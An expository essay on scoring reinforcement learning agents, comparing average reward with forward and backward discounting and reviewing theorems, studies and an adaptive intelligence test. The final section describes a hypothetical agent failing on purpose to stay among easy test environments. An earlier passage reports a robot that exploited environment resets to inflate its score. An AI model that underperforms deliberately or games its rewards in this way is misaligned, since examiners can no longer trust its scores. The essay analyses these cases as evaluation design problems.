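Let Uₘ be the average reward from interaction 1 to interaction m. For the discounted value, take a list of weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … and let Γₖ be the sum of all the weights from γₖ onward. The discounted value from interaction k is

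Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …) / Γₖ

Dividing by Γₖ keeps V on the same scale as the rewards. The usual forward discounting, with a single factor γ, is also called geometric discounting. With γ = 1/2, Vₖ is rₖ/2 + rₖ₊₁/4 + rₖ₊₂/8 + ⋯. The theorem holds for any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum, and for any rewards that stay between fixed limits.

The average score U counts rewards up to interaction m, while the discounted score V counts only rewards from interaction k onward. Hutter proves that if U and V both converge as m and k go to infinity, their limits are equal.

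The averaged score U and the discounted score V can each fail to converge as k grows. Whether convergence of one guarantees convergence of the other depends on how the effective horizon changes with k. If the horizon grows in proportion to k or faster, V converges whenever U does. If it grows in proportion to k or more slowly, U converges whenever V does.

Without the requirement that the weights never increase, the two limits can differ. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and only the zeros have any weight, V is always 0 while the average tends to 1/2. Hutter also gives an example with smooth weights that rise and fall in longer and longer waves, where U tends to 0.5 and V to about 0.18.

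### How far ahead the discounted value looks

Hutter defines the effective horizon at interaction k as the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half of Γₖ. Under geometric discounting, this number is the same at every k: 1 step for a factor of 0.5 and about 14 for 0.95. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the weight. This horizon is also constant under geometric discounting. For 99% of the weight, it is 7 steps for a factor of 0.5 and 459 for 0.99.

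With other weights, the horizon grows. If interaction k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the weights from k onward add up to 1/k. This sum halves when k doubles, so the horizon at interaction k is k steps. Hutter recommends weights of this kind, known as quadratic discounting, partly because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. He compares such an agent to people, who at age k seldom plan for more than the next k years.

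| Discounting | Weight of interaction k | Effective horizon at k | Does a limit for U guarantee one for V? | Does a limit for V guarantee one for U? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵏ | Constant | No | Yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | Yes | Yes |
| Power, with ε > 0 | 1/k¹⁺ᵋ | About (2^(1/ε) − 1) × k | Yes | Yes |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | About k² | Yes | No |

### Alternating rewards

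Suppose an agent earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … forever. Its average tends to 1/2. Under forward halving, the value from any interaction that pays 1 is

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

and the value from any interaction that pays 0 is half of that, or 1/3. V therefore alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 forever and has no limit. For a general factor γ, it alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.99 the two values are 0.5025 and 0.4975, which are very close, but V still never settles.

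The halved running total does the same in the other direction. Once the examiner divides it by the sum of its weights, it ends up alternating between 2/3 after each 1 and 1/3 after each 0.

In fact, with any fixed factor, V can settle only if the rewards themselves do. The definition of V gives Vₖ = (1 − γ)rₖ + γVₖ₊₁, and solving for the reward gives

rₖ = (Vₖ − γVₖ₊₁) / (1 − γ)

If V tends to some number, the right-hand side tends to the same number, and so do the rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, the agent must therefore always succeed or always fail from some point on. The same algebra works for the halved running total. So if a geometrically discounted score has a limit, it agrees with the average, but only because the agent eventually earns almost the same reward at every step. For example, if an agent succeeds at random half the time, its average tends to 1/2 but its V has no limit.

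### Why linear growth is the dividing line

If the agent succeeds once, fails twice, succeeds three times, fails four times, and so on, its average still tends to 1/2, because each run is short compared with everything before it. But the runs eventually become much longer than any fixed horizon, so a geometrically discounted V is close to 1 at the start of a long run of successes and close to 0 at the start of a long run of failures. A discount factor of 0.999 only delays this until the runs are several thousand steps long.

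With quadratic weights, V tends to 1/2. At interaction 5,000, a run is about 100 steps long, so the horizon of 5,000 steps covers dozens of runs. A horizon that grows in proportion to k is enough in general for the same reason. The average settles only if each run becomes a vanishing share of the history, and a horizon proportional to that history then contains more and more runs.

Hutter's proof also gives a bound on the difference. Suppose the average stays within ε of its limit from interaction k − 1 onward. Then Vₖ is within

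(1 + 2(k − 1)γₖ/Γₖ) × ε

of the same limit. For quadratic weights, the bracket is always less than 3, so V has to follow the average to its limit. For halving, γₖ/Γₖ is 1/2 and the bracket equals k. In the alternating example, the average is within about 1/(2k) of its limit, so the bound for halving stays near 1/2 and never forces V to settle.

Conversely, V settles only if runs become short compared with the horizon. If the horizon grows no faster than k, those runs also become short compared with the history, so the average settles too. If the horizon grows faster than k, V can settle while runs stay long enough to keep the average from settling.

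Hutter's example of this has runs that double in length: one success, two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on. The average is 1/3 at the end of every run of failures and about 2/3 at the end of every long run of successes, so it has no limit. But the nearly harmonic weights have a horizon of about k², which contains more and more runs as k grows, so V tends to 1/2. It converges slowly and is still about 0.51 at interaction 1,048,576, where a run of successes begins. The horizon of quadratic weights is too short for this sequence, so their V swings between 1/3 and 2/3 just as the average does.

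These conditions can't be relaxed. For any weights that never increase but whose horizon violates one of them, Hutter constructs a reward sequence for which one limit exists and the other doesn't.

### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, which is a stronger assumption than Hutter makes. In a Markov decision process, the agent can see which state the environment is in, and the chance of each next state and the expected reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. A policy can then simply assign an action to each state.

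An agent that follows a fixed policy typically spends a stable fraction of its time in each state. These fractions form the stationary distribution. If we draw the agent's current state from this distribution, its next state has the same distribution. The policy's average reward is the sum of each state's expected reward times the fraction of time the agent spends there.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use this to connect the two scores. Let v(s) be the discounted value from state s, without dividing by the sum of the weights. It equals the expected reward in s plus γ times the expected value from the next state. Now average both sides over the stationary distribution. The rewards average to the policy's average reward r̄. The next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the values on both sides have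 the same average v̄, and

v̄ = r̄ + γv̄, which gives v̄ = r̄ / (1 − γ)

This holds for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. In the alternating example, the discounted value divided by the sum of the weights is 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half. The mean of these is 1/2, which is the average reward.

Naik and colleagues also describe an environment where this result is easy to misread. From a starting state, an agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or go right for a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, always going left averages 0.2 per step and always going right averages 0.4. But with a discount factor of 1/2, the starting state has a value of about 1.03 if the agent always goes left and about 0.13 if it always goes right.

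| Discounted value with γ = 1/2 | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting state | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Averaged over all five states of the route | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The averaged values are exactly twice the average rewards, as the identity requires, and they rank the policies correctly. But an agent that chooses a route by comparing discounted values does so at the starting state, where the choice arises, and goes left. It would go right only if 2γ⁴ were greater than 1, which requires a discount factor above about 0.84.

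A version of the identity holds for any history, with no assumptions about states. Suppose an examiner uses the update ρ ← (ρ + r)/2, starting from 0, and records the score after every interaction. After m interactions, the sum of these scores equals the sum of the rewards minus the latest score. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mean of the scores is therefore within 1/m of the average reward. After 100 interactions, it is within 0.01 of the average reward, although the final score alone may not be.

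### Discount factors close to 1

Hutter keeps the weights fixed and moves the starting point, but one can also compare the scores by keeping the starting point at interaction 1 and moving the discount factor γ toward 1. *Tauberian theorem for value functions* (2016) builds on a classical result that the long-run average and the discounted average then have the same limit. In the alternating example, the value from the first interaction is 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.67 for γ = 0.5, 0.526 for γ = 0.9 and 0.5025 for γ = 0.99. This value tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, but V has no limit if γ stays fixed at any of these factors and the starting point moves.

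The remaining gap can also be bounded for a Markov decision process in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) uses a lemma that compares the best possible discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, with the best possible average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, they differ by at most (1 − γ)D, where D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between. If D is 20, the gap is at most 0.2 for a discount factor of 0.99. For a factor of 0.5, the bound is 10, which is useless because both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

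Averaging and discounting can give similar values but different best policies. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1, no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. A policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times. There are finitely many policies, so their ranking stays the same above the last crossing.

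Under the same conditions, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) show in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that multiplying a policy's discounted value by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1 gives its average reward. So if one policy's discounted value is at least as high as another's for every γ near 1, its average reward is also at least as high.

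The converse fails because the long-run average ignores anything the agent earns in a limited time. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions, after which the agent earns nothing forever:

| Action | Rewards | Discounted value | Value at γ = 3/8 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | 1.125 | −1.08 |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

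All three actions have a long-run average of 0, so all are optimal on average, but only A is Blackwell-optimal. A is best for discount factors below 1/4, B between 1/4 and 1/2, and A again above 1/2, except that C ties with it at exactly 3/4. An algorithm that solves the problem at 3/4 could therefore return C. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier researchers, including Dewanto and Gallagher, overlooked such ties when treating any discount factor above the threshold as safe. Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct environments with only two policies in which the better policy changes as many times as desired as the discount factor goes from 0 to 1.

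A policy that is best on average may not be Blackwell-optimal, even if every policy keeps returning to every state, though Dewanto and Gallagher hold that it is. Suppose that in state Y the agent earns 0 and moves to X. In X, it can earn 1 and move to Y, or earn 0.75 and then stay or move to Y with equal chances. Both choices average 1/2 per step, but always taking the 1 has a higher discounted value for every discount factor below 1. The claim does hold if only one policy is best on average, because a Blackwell-optimal policy always exists and is also best on average, so it must be that one.

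How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the environment. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of environments in which the discount factor must be exponentially closer to 1 as the number of states grows. In one version with seven states, an agent can wait at the start for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of -1 to attempt a climb. It must complete six steps in a row, each with a 10% chance of success, and any failure sends it back to the start. If it reaches the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

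Climbing has the best long-run average reward, because the agent is certain to reach the top eventually. But reaching the top takes about 1.1 million steps on average, and discounting favors climbing only when the discount factor is above about 0.999999. In a test of 1,000 interactions, the climber would almost certainly still be failing, with an average reward of about −0.9, while an agent that did nothing would score 0.

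### After fifty interactions

In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) call the long-run average "often too asymptotic". The same is true of Hutter's V, because letting k grow discards every early interaction. Hernández-Orallo notes that Hutter has to remove infinitely many cycles from the start to make the two scores equal. An examiner who discounts a whole record from its first interaction is calculating V₁, which the theorem doesn't cover.

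Suppose a late starter earns 0 for the first 40 interactions and 0.8 in each one after that, while a steady agent always earns 0.6. U and V both tend to 0.8 for the late starter and are always 0.6 for the steady agent. The theorem applies, and in the long run the late starter scores higher on both.

| Score, divided by the sum of its weights | Late starter after 50 | Late starter after 1,000 | Steady agent |
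|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Halved running total | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Forward halving from interaction 1 | Below 10⁻¹² | Below 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

After 50 interactions, the late starter ranks far behind by the average but well ahead by the halved running total. The average ranks it ahead only after interaction 160. Forward halving from interaction 1 always ranks it behind, because its first 40 rewards are zero.

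Boone and Tuynman call an agent's long-run average reward its gain, and the total amount by which its rewards exceed or fall short of that average its bias. An agent's expected average after n steps is usually close to its gain plus its bias divided by n. The late starter has a gain of 0.8 and a bias of −32, so an examiner would have to wait 32/0.2 = 160 steps for its average to catch up with the steady agent's 0.6. With a gain of 0.61 and the same bias, the wait would be 3,200 steps. The theorems compare only gains, but the result of a 50-step test may depend mostly on biases, and random variation in the rewards adds further error.

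The first 50 rewards alone don't restrict the limit. An agent that has failed 50 times could succeed forever afterward, and its U and V would both tend to 1. To predict the long run from a short record, an examiner has to assume something about the agent and the environment, for instance that the agent has finished learning and the tasks will stay the same.

Calculating V from a short record is also a problem, because V depends on rewards that come after interaction k. With halving, the examiner can calculate V₄₀ almost exactly from a 50-interaction record, but interactions 40 to 46 have 99% of the weight. With quadratic weights, for which a limit of either score guarantees the other, nearly half of the weight of V₂₅ belongs to interactions after the 50th, which never took place.

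## Do the arguments for discounting apply to evaluation?

Researchers usually justify forward discounting from the position of an agent that hasn't received its rewards yet. The agent doesn't know how long it will last, it may have to plan for an endless future, and it still has to learn which actions lead to reward. An examiner at the end of a test already has a record of every reward and knows how long the agent lasted. A few of the reasons for discounting still apply to the examiner, but most don't.

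### The task may end

Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish discounting that is part of an environment from discounting that a researcher adds to it. One of their examples of the first kind is the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the task, such as someone shutting down a robot. If the task continues after each step with probability γ, the agent should discount by γ to maximize its expected total reward.

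Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, extend this to any distribution of task lengths. The weight of step h is the probability that the task lasts at least h steps. Their examples include visits to an online platform, whose lengths vary in a predictable way. If half the visitors leave after 5 steps and the rest after 20, the first five rewards have weight 1, the next fifteen have weight 1/2, and later rewards have weight 0.

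If tests end at random, an examiner shouldn't discount the rewards, because later rewards already have less expected weight. With a 90% chance of continuing after each reward, the tenth is recorded only 39% of the time. Discounting by 0.9 per step as well would cut its expected weight to 15%. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) contains a similar result for environments that return to their starting point with probability 1 − γ at each step. The long-run average reward is then exactly 1 − γ times the discounted value, so an examiner can measure the discounted value by plain averaging.

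Forward discounting makes sense when the test has a fixed length but real use doesn't. Suppose an examiner runs each agent for 50 steps and wants to know how much it would earn from visitors who each have a 10% chance of leaving after every step. Discounting the record by 0.9 per step estimates this well, since only 0.5% of the weight lies beyond step 50. The factor is then the probability that a visitor stays for another step, which the examiner can measure. But Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant factor may be inaccurate if the ending depends on the agent's actions, and visitors probably leave sooner when an agent serves them badly.

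### Finite sums

Discounting keeps an agent's total reward finite when a task never ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a total of 100. Introductions to the field, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still give this reason for discounting. It doesn't apply to a finite history, whose total is always finite.

Even when a task is endless and its total reward could be infinite, discounting is only one solution. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Ronald Howard turned to the average reward for this reason in 1960, and David Blackwell took up discounting for the same reason two years later.

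### Money and speed

A payment today is worth more than the same payment next year, because the recipient can invest it. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, which is about 1% when γ is 0.99. At that rate, if the agent acts once a second, a reward loses half its value in 69 seconds. At a realistic interest rate of 5% a year, the last reward in a 10,000-step test would be worth 99.998% of the first.

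The argument from money supports discounting when the rewards are real payments spread over years, and the examiner should then discount by date rather than by interaction. It gives no reason to discount test marks, which don't earn interest.

An examiner may also want to reward agents for finishing quickly. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) train language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with the length of the reasoning. On several sets of math problems, the models gave substantially shorter responses and matched the accuracy of models trained without discounting.

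They report accuracy and length separately, however, instead of using the discounted reward as their measure of success. One of their theoretical examples shows why that is wise. One policy always succeeds in three or four steps, while another takes two steps but sometimes fails. If the first policy is equally likely to take three or four steps and the second succeeds 90% of the time, the second has the higher discounted value for every factor below about 0.93. An examiner who saw only that value couldn't tell whether an agent was more accurate or just faster.

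### Easier learning

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value and repeatedly replace it with the best available sum of the next reward and γ times the estimated value of the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after this update. This makes the update a contraction, so the estimates approach the right values from any starting point.

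With exact updates, the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At a factor of 1, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that the simplest average-reward version of the method may never converge.

Discounting also helps in practice. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that use neural networks generally perform much more stably with a lower discount factor, even when the real objective contains no discounting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), larger factors helped an agent plan further ahead but made its learning less stable. Discounting helps theorists too. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) notes that many analyses of average reward build on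 techniques for discounted problems.

None of this helps an examiner, who only has to add up recorded rewards and has no estimates that might fail to converge. Dewanto and Gallagher also credit discounting with reducing the noise in some of the estimates agents learn from. But when scoring a finished record, forward discounting makes the score noisier than the average, as backward discounting does.

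### Consistent preferences

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave another argument in 1960, deriving discounting from conditions on rational choice. A simplified version assumes that someone values a series of rewards by a weighted sum, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. It also assumes that putting the same reward in front of two series never changes which one the person prefers.

If a reward of x at step 1 is exactly as good as a reward of y at step 2, then w₁x = w₂y. Putting a common reward in front delays both by a step, so w₂x = w₃y. Dividing one equation by the other gives w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so each weight is the same multiple of the one before.

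That gives geometric weights, where each weight is a fixed multiple of the one before, but the weights don't have to shrink. In an endless series the multiple must be below 1 to keep the sum finite. In a finite history it can be 1, which gives the total reward. It can also be 2, which ranks histories of equal length the same way the halved running total does. An examiner can therefore accept the condition and still have no reason to favor early rewards.

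Consistency matters for an agent because an agent with inconsistent weights may make a plan and later abandon it without learning anything new. This reason doesn't apply to an examiner scoring a finished test, who has no plan to carry out.

### Can discounting rank policies?

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is flawed even as an agent's goal when a task has no natural end, such as managing a warehouse's inventory. The task itself may give no basis for choosing the discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a factor artificial. When they used Q-learning to train an agent to cross a grid, factors below about 0.83 led to worse policies, and factors well above that slowed learning. This threshold changed with the size of the environment and its rewards.

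*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the best effective horizon depends on the task. Effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best for an agent collecting scattered rewards, but 128 steps worked best when it had to search four rooms for a large prize.

The deeper objection concerns function approximation. In a small environment, an agent can keep a table with an entry for every state, but in a large one it has to use a formula, such as a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers than states. Changing the agent's behavior in one state then usually changes it in others, so the agent can't represent every possible policy.

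Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. This definition may not rank two policies, because each may be better from some states. This isn't a problem when the agent uses a table, since some policy is always best from every state. But an agent with function approximation may be unable to represent that policy. It then needs the best policy it can represent, and there may be none that is best from every state.

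For example, suppose an environment alternates between states X and Y. Button 1 gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, while button 2 gives 0 in X and 1.2 in Y. The agent has no memory and can't tell X from Y, so it has to act the same way in both, which is an extreme case of function approximation. The table uses a discount factor of 1/2.

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
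| Button 1 in X, button 2 in Y | 2.13 | 2.27 | 1.1 |
| Always button 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Always button 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.6 |

The first policy is best from both states, but this agent can't follow it. Of the other two, button 1 is better from X and button 2 is better from Y. Choosing buttons at random gives values in between, so no available policy is best from both states. Under average reward, button 2 is the best available choice from both states.

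Naik and colleagues consider several repairs. Averaging each policy's discounted values over the states requires choosing how much weight each state gets. Weighting only the starting state overemphasizes the beginning of an endless task. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them ranks policies the same way as average reward, whatever the discount factor. Any other weighting is extra information that someone has to supply.

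Raising the factor also works in this example, because button 2 is better from both states at any factor above 5/6. But the agent doesn't know that threshold in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as the factor approaches 1.

Defenders of discounting can reply that many tasks restart repeatedly. Ayoub and colleagues average discounted values over the questions a language model must answer, so they can compare any two models. They prove that, in any finite set of policies, some are best for every discount factor close enough to 1. These policies have the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate ones, the shortest successful responses. So a limited choice of policies doesn't by itself make discounting meaningless.

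This reply limits the objection but doesn't refute it, because Naik and colleagues are concerned only with tasks that never restart. They also accept that a discount factor may be useful inside an algorithm. Average reward has its own weaknesses as a goal. Rewards earned in a limited time don't affect it, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that few algorithms combine it with deep neural networks.

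Any fixed weights turn a finite record into one number, so an examiner doesn't face quite the same problem. But the ranking can still depend on where the test started. In a ten-step test of the two available policies, forward halving ranks button 1 higher if the test starts in X and button 2 higher if it starts in Y. The average ranks button 2 higher in both cases.

### Training with discounting and scoring by the average

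*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* shows how much a good training formula can differ from the evaluation measure. The study trained four well-known algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on 15 simulated robot tasks, such as walking and swimming. Each algorithm ran ten times for 3 million steps, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, but was scored by its plain average reward over the last 10,000 steps.

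Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. This happened even though the larger factor has an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps instead of 100, which should bring it closer to maximizing the average. On the task where a humanoid robot had to walk and was reset after a fall, the trained agent's advantage over a random agent shrank by 42% to 75%. The main exception was swimming, where the longer horizon increased the advantage by about 700% for both TD3 and SAC, although none of the algorithms learned to swim reasonably well in most runs.

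If matching the goal to the measure were all that mattered, the higher discount factor should have given the better result much more often. Evidently, the difficulty of learning with it usually outweighed the benefit of the better match.

Part of the difficulty is that discounted values become large and almost equal. *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states with a single reward of 3 per lap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three values are about 101, 100 and 99. Only the differences between them help an agent choose actions, but it must also learn the shared 100. With a factor of 0.999, the shared part would be about 1,000.

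One solution, called reward centering, is to subtract an estimate of the average reward from every reward before learning. The values in the loop then become about 1, 0 and −1. When the same researchers added this to their four algorithms, the mean improvement over the 15 tasks was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's figure comes mostly from swimming, and its mean improvement on the other 14 tasks was only 7%. The researchers averaged rewards over the whole run, so an algorithm could score higher by learning faster as well as by performing better at the end.

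Average-reward learning takes the idea one step further and drops the discount factor. Where ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate toward

r + γ × (best estimated value of the next state)

the average-reward version, with r̄ as the estimated average, uses

r − r̄ + (best estimated value of the next state)

Scoring agents by their average reward doesn't guarantee sensible behavior, however. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot with a version of SAC that both discounts and centers rewards. The robot received 1 for every step without a fall, plus a reward for forward speed. In most runs it got a higher average than with ordinary SAC, but its total between resets stayed below 1,000, roughly what it could have got by standing still. It had learned to dive forward, fall, and let the environment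 stand it up again.

Diving is faster than hopping, and the agent loses little reward by falling when another attempt follows immediately. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, and the new version then did as well as ordinary SAC on the original total. The two conflicting scores differed in whether they counted the rewards after a fall, and neither used discounting.

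### Good for design, bad for measurement

These results fit Hernández-Orallo's position that discounting can work well in an agent's design but shouldn't be used to evaluate the agent externally, because it gives the most weight to the early period, when the agent is still exploring.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 interactions have 63% of the weight even in an endless test. Legg and Hutter's slow explorer, with its 80 poor steps at the start, would never score above about 0.56, so it would always rank behind the agent that earns a steady 0.9. Weights that fade more slowly can favor early interactions even more. Under quadratic discounting, the first interaction has half the weight in a long test, and the first ten have 91%.

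A discount factor very close to 1 avoids the problem in a short test. At 0.9999, the last of 1,000 rewards has about 90% of the weight of the first. But the score is then nearly the same as the average, and in a test of 100,000 steps the first tenth of the rewards would again have 63% of the weight.

The objection is weaker if the agent doesn't learn during the test. If such an agent faces similar tasks throughout, its expected reward is the same at the beginning and the end, so discounting makes its score noisier but doesn't bias it. The objection fails when the examiner cares mainly about early rewards, for example because visitors soon leave.

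It doesn't apply to the halved running total, which gives almost no weight to early exploration. The slow explorer's halved score, divided by the sum of the weights, is above 0.99 within seven steps after it stops exploring. Hernández-Orallo wants to stop agents from profiting from a bad start, which is a reason against halving, but only for an examiner who shares that aim.

### When recent rewards should count more

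Researchers who train agents already favor recent rewards, though they rarely call it discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the usual measure of final performance is the average result over the last several episodes. The study with 15 robot tasks compared discount factors using less than 1% of each run. *The Open Ant* (2026), which introduces a walking robot for research, measures performance by average reward per second over a moving window whose length the user chooses.

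Learning algorithms that need a running estimate of average reward often update it in the same way as the halved running total, but much more slowly. In Farrahi and Mahmood's algorithm, each new reward moves the estimate 0.03% of the way instead of halfway, so roughly the latest 2,300 steps carry half the weight.

The best argument for weighting recent rewards more is that an agent's ability can change, so an old reward may reveal little about how it will do next. The economist John Muth showed in 1960 that if the quantity to forecast drifts at random, exponential weights can give the best forecast. Suppose ability changes at each step by a random amount with variance d², and each reward equals ability plus independent noise with variance σ². In a long record, the best weight λ for the newest reward satisfies

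λ²/(1 − λ) = d²/σ²

Older rewards then lose weight by a factor of 1 − λ per step. If ability never changes, d is 0 and the best forecast is the plain average. The formula also shows how fast an agent would have to change to justify a given factor. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, σ is about 0.5, which gives these approximate values:

| Factor by which old rewards fade | Typical change in success rate per step |
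|---|---|
| 0.5 (halving) | 35 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0.999 | 0.05 percentage points |

Halving is therefore best only for an agent whose ability changes greatly from one step to the next. To estimate most agents' present ability, an examiner should use a factor much closer to 1.

The complaint that discount factors are arbitrary also applies to evaluation, because an examiner can make an agent look better or worse by changing how quickly old rewards lose weight. But the examiner can estimate the rate of change from earlier records and use it to set the factor before the test. A factor chosen to keep learning stable has no such connection to what the examiner wants to know.

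Recency weighting is most useful for monitoring an agent after release. Suppose an agent has completed 90% of 10,000 tasks. Then a website it relies on changes, and its success rate falls to 50%. After 69 more tasks, its expected recency-weighted score, with a discount factor of 0.99, has fallen to 0.7. Its plain average is still about 0.897 and would not fall to 0.7 until 10,000 tasks after the change. Random variation in the weighted score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.035, so a drop of 0.2 is easy to see. With a discount factor of 0.5, a single score would be too noisy for the operator to tell the breakdown from bad luck.

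## What happens when these scores are used in real tests?

In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used average reward to compare people and a Q-learning agent. Their prototype test, Λone, uses the Λ (lambda) family of environments, in which the examinee moves from cell to cell collecting rewards left by two other agents, Good and Evil. The examiner averages these rewards for each exercise.

Good and Evil repeat the same list of moves, such as 201210200, where each digit stands for an action and 0 means staying put. The examinee sees every cell and its contents, but has to work out from the rewards which symbol is Good and where it will go next. The environments are balanced because Good and Evil differ only in the sign of their rewards.

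### People against Q-learning

The 20 people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, and Q-learning took the same 20 tests. Each test had seven exercises, ranging from three to nine cells.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = .506); chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a lead of about 0.05 for the people to one of about 0.09 for Q-learning. Both did worse when the list of moves was more complex, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

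Q-learning had some advantages, since Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned it for this kind of environment. They chose a discount factor of 0.35, which has an effective horizon of only about 1.5 steps, but graded the algorithm on its average reward over whole exercises. They also tuned it in sessions of 10,000 steps, much longer than the exercises, which can matter a lot for a slow learner. In their companion experiment with one eight-cell environment, Q-learning took a long time to overtake an agent that moved to Good whenever Good was next to it. That agent's average settled near 0.5, while an agent that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83.

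Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they took its tie with people as a sign that the test was missing something. Good and Evil repeat their moves whatever the examinee does, and nothing learned in one exercise helps much in the next. So people got little use out of their ability to build on what they know or to deal with others who react to them. The researchers proposed environments that call for more of both, but admitted that their sample might also have been too small.

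We can learn little about averaging from the tie, because the researchers didn't try any other scoring rule and the paper gives only averages for whole exercises. If the people had worked out the patterns late, halving might have put them well ahead. But if the rewards were independent, the random error in a seven-exercise test would have been almost four times as large under halving as under averaging.

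### A test that adjusts to the agent

The 2011 comparison used fixed exercises. In the full anytime test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed, the first environment is very simple and lasts one microsecond. If R is the agent's average reward there, the next environment's complexity and time limit are

complexity ← complexity × (1 + R/2)

time ← time × 1.5

A perfect score of 1 raises the complexity by half, a score of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a score of −1 halves it. The time grows by half whatever the score. The agent never gets the same environment twice, and if no unused environment is left at the current level, the complexity goes up by 1. Whenever the examiner stops the test, the final score is the plain average of the scores from all the environments used.

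The test starts at a microsecond because the examiner may know nothing about the agent's speed. This greatly lowers the score of a person who needs four seconds per action. The first 38 environments together last just under ten seconds, and none lasts long enough for that person to act, so the score in each is 0. After about 21 minutes and 50 environments, a person who got a perfect score in each of the last 12 would finish with 12/50, or 0.24.

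Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to affect the score, but its effect shrinks as the test goes on. An examiner who knows something about the agent can also start with a longer time limit. For cases where speed shouldn't count, they describe a version that limits the number of steps instead of the time (to 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and so on). They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. An agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the step-limited one is probably slow but intelligent.

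The test also weighs interactions very unequally, although it uses only plain averages. In the example, the person has time for one action in the 39th environment and about 106 in the 50th. Each environment counts equally in the final score, so the one earlier action matters as much as all the actions in the 50th environment together. This resembles forward discounting.

#### Failing on purpose

An agent might try to stay among easy environments by failing deliberately. Suppose the test moved up one level of difficulty after any positive score and down one after any negative score. The agent could score 1 in an easy environment, then −0.01 at the next level, and return to the easier level. By repeating this, it would average almost 0.5 without facing a hard environment.

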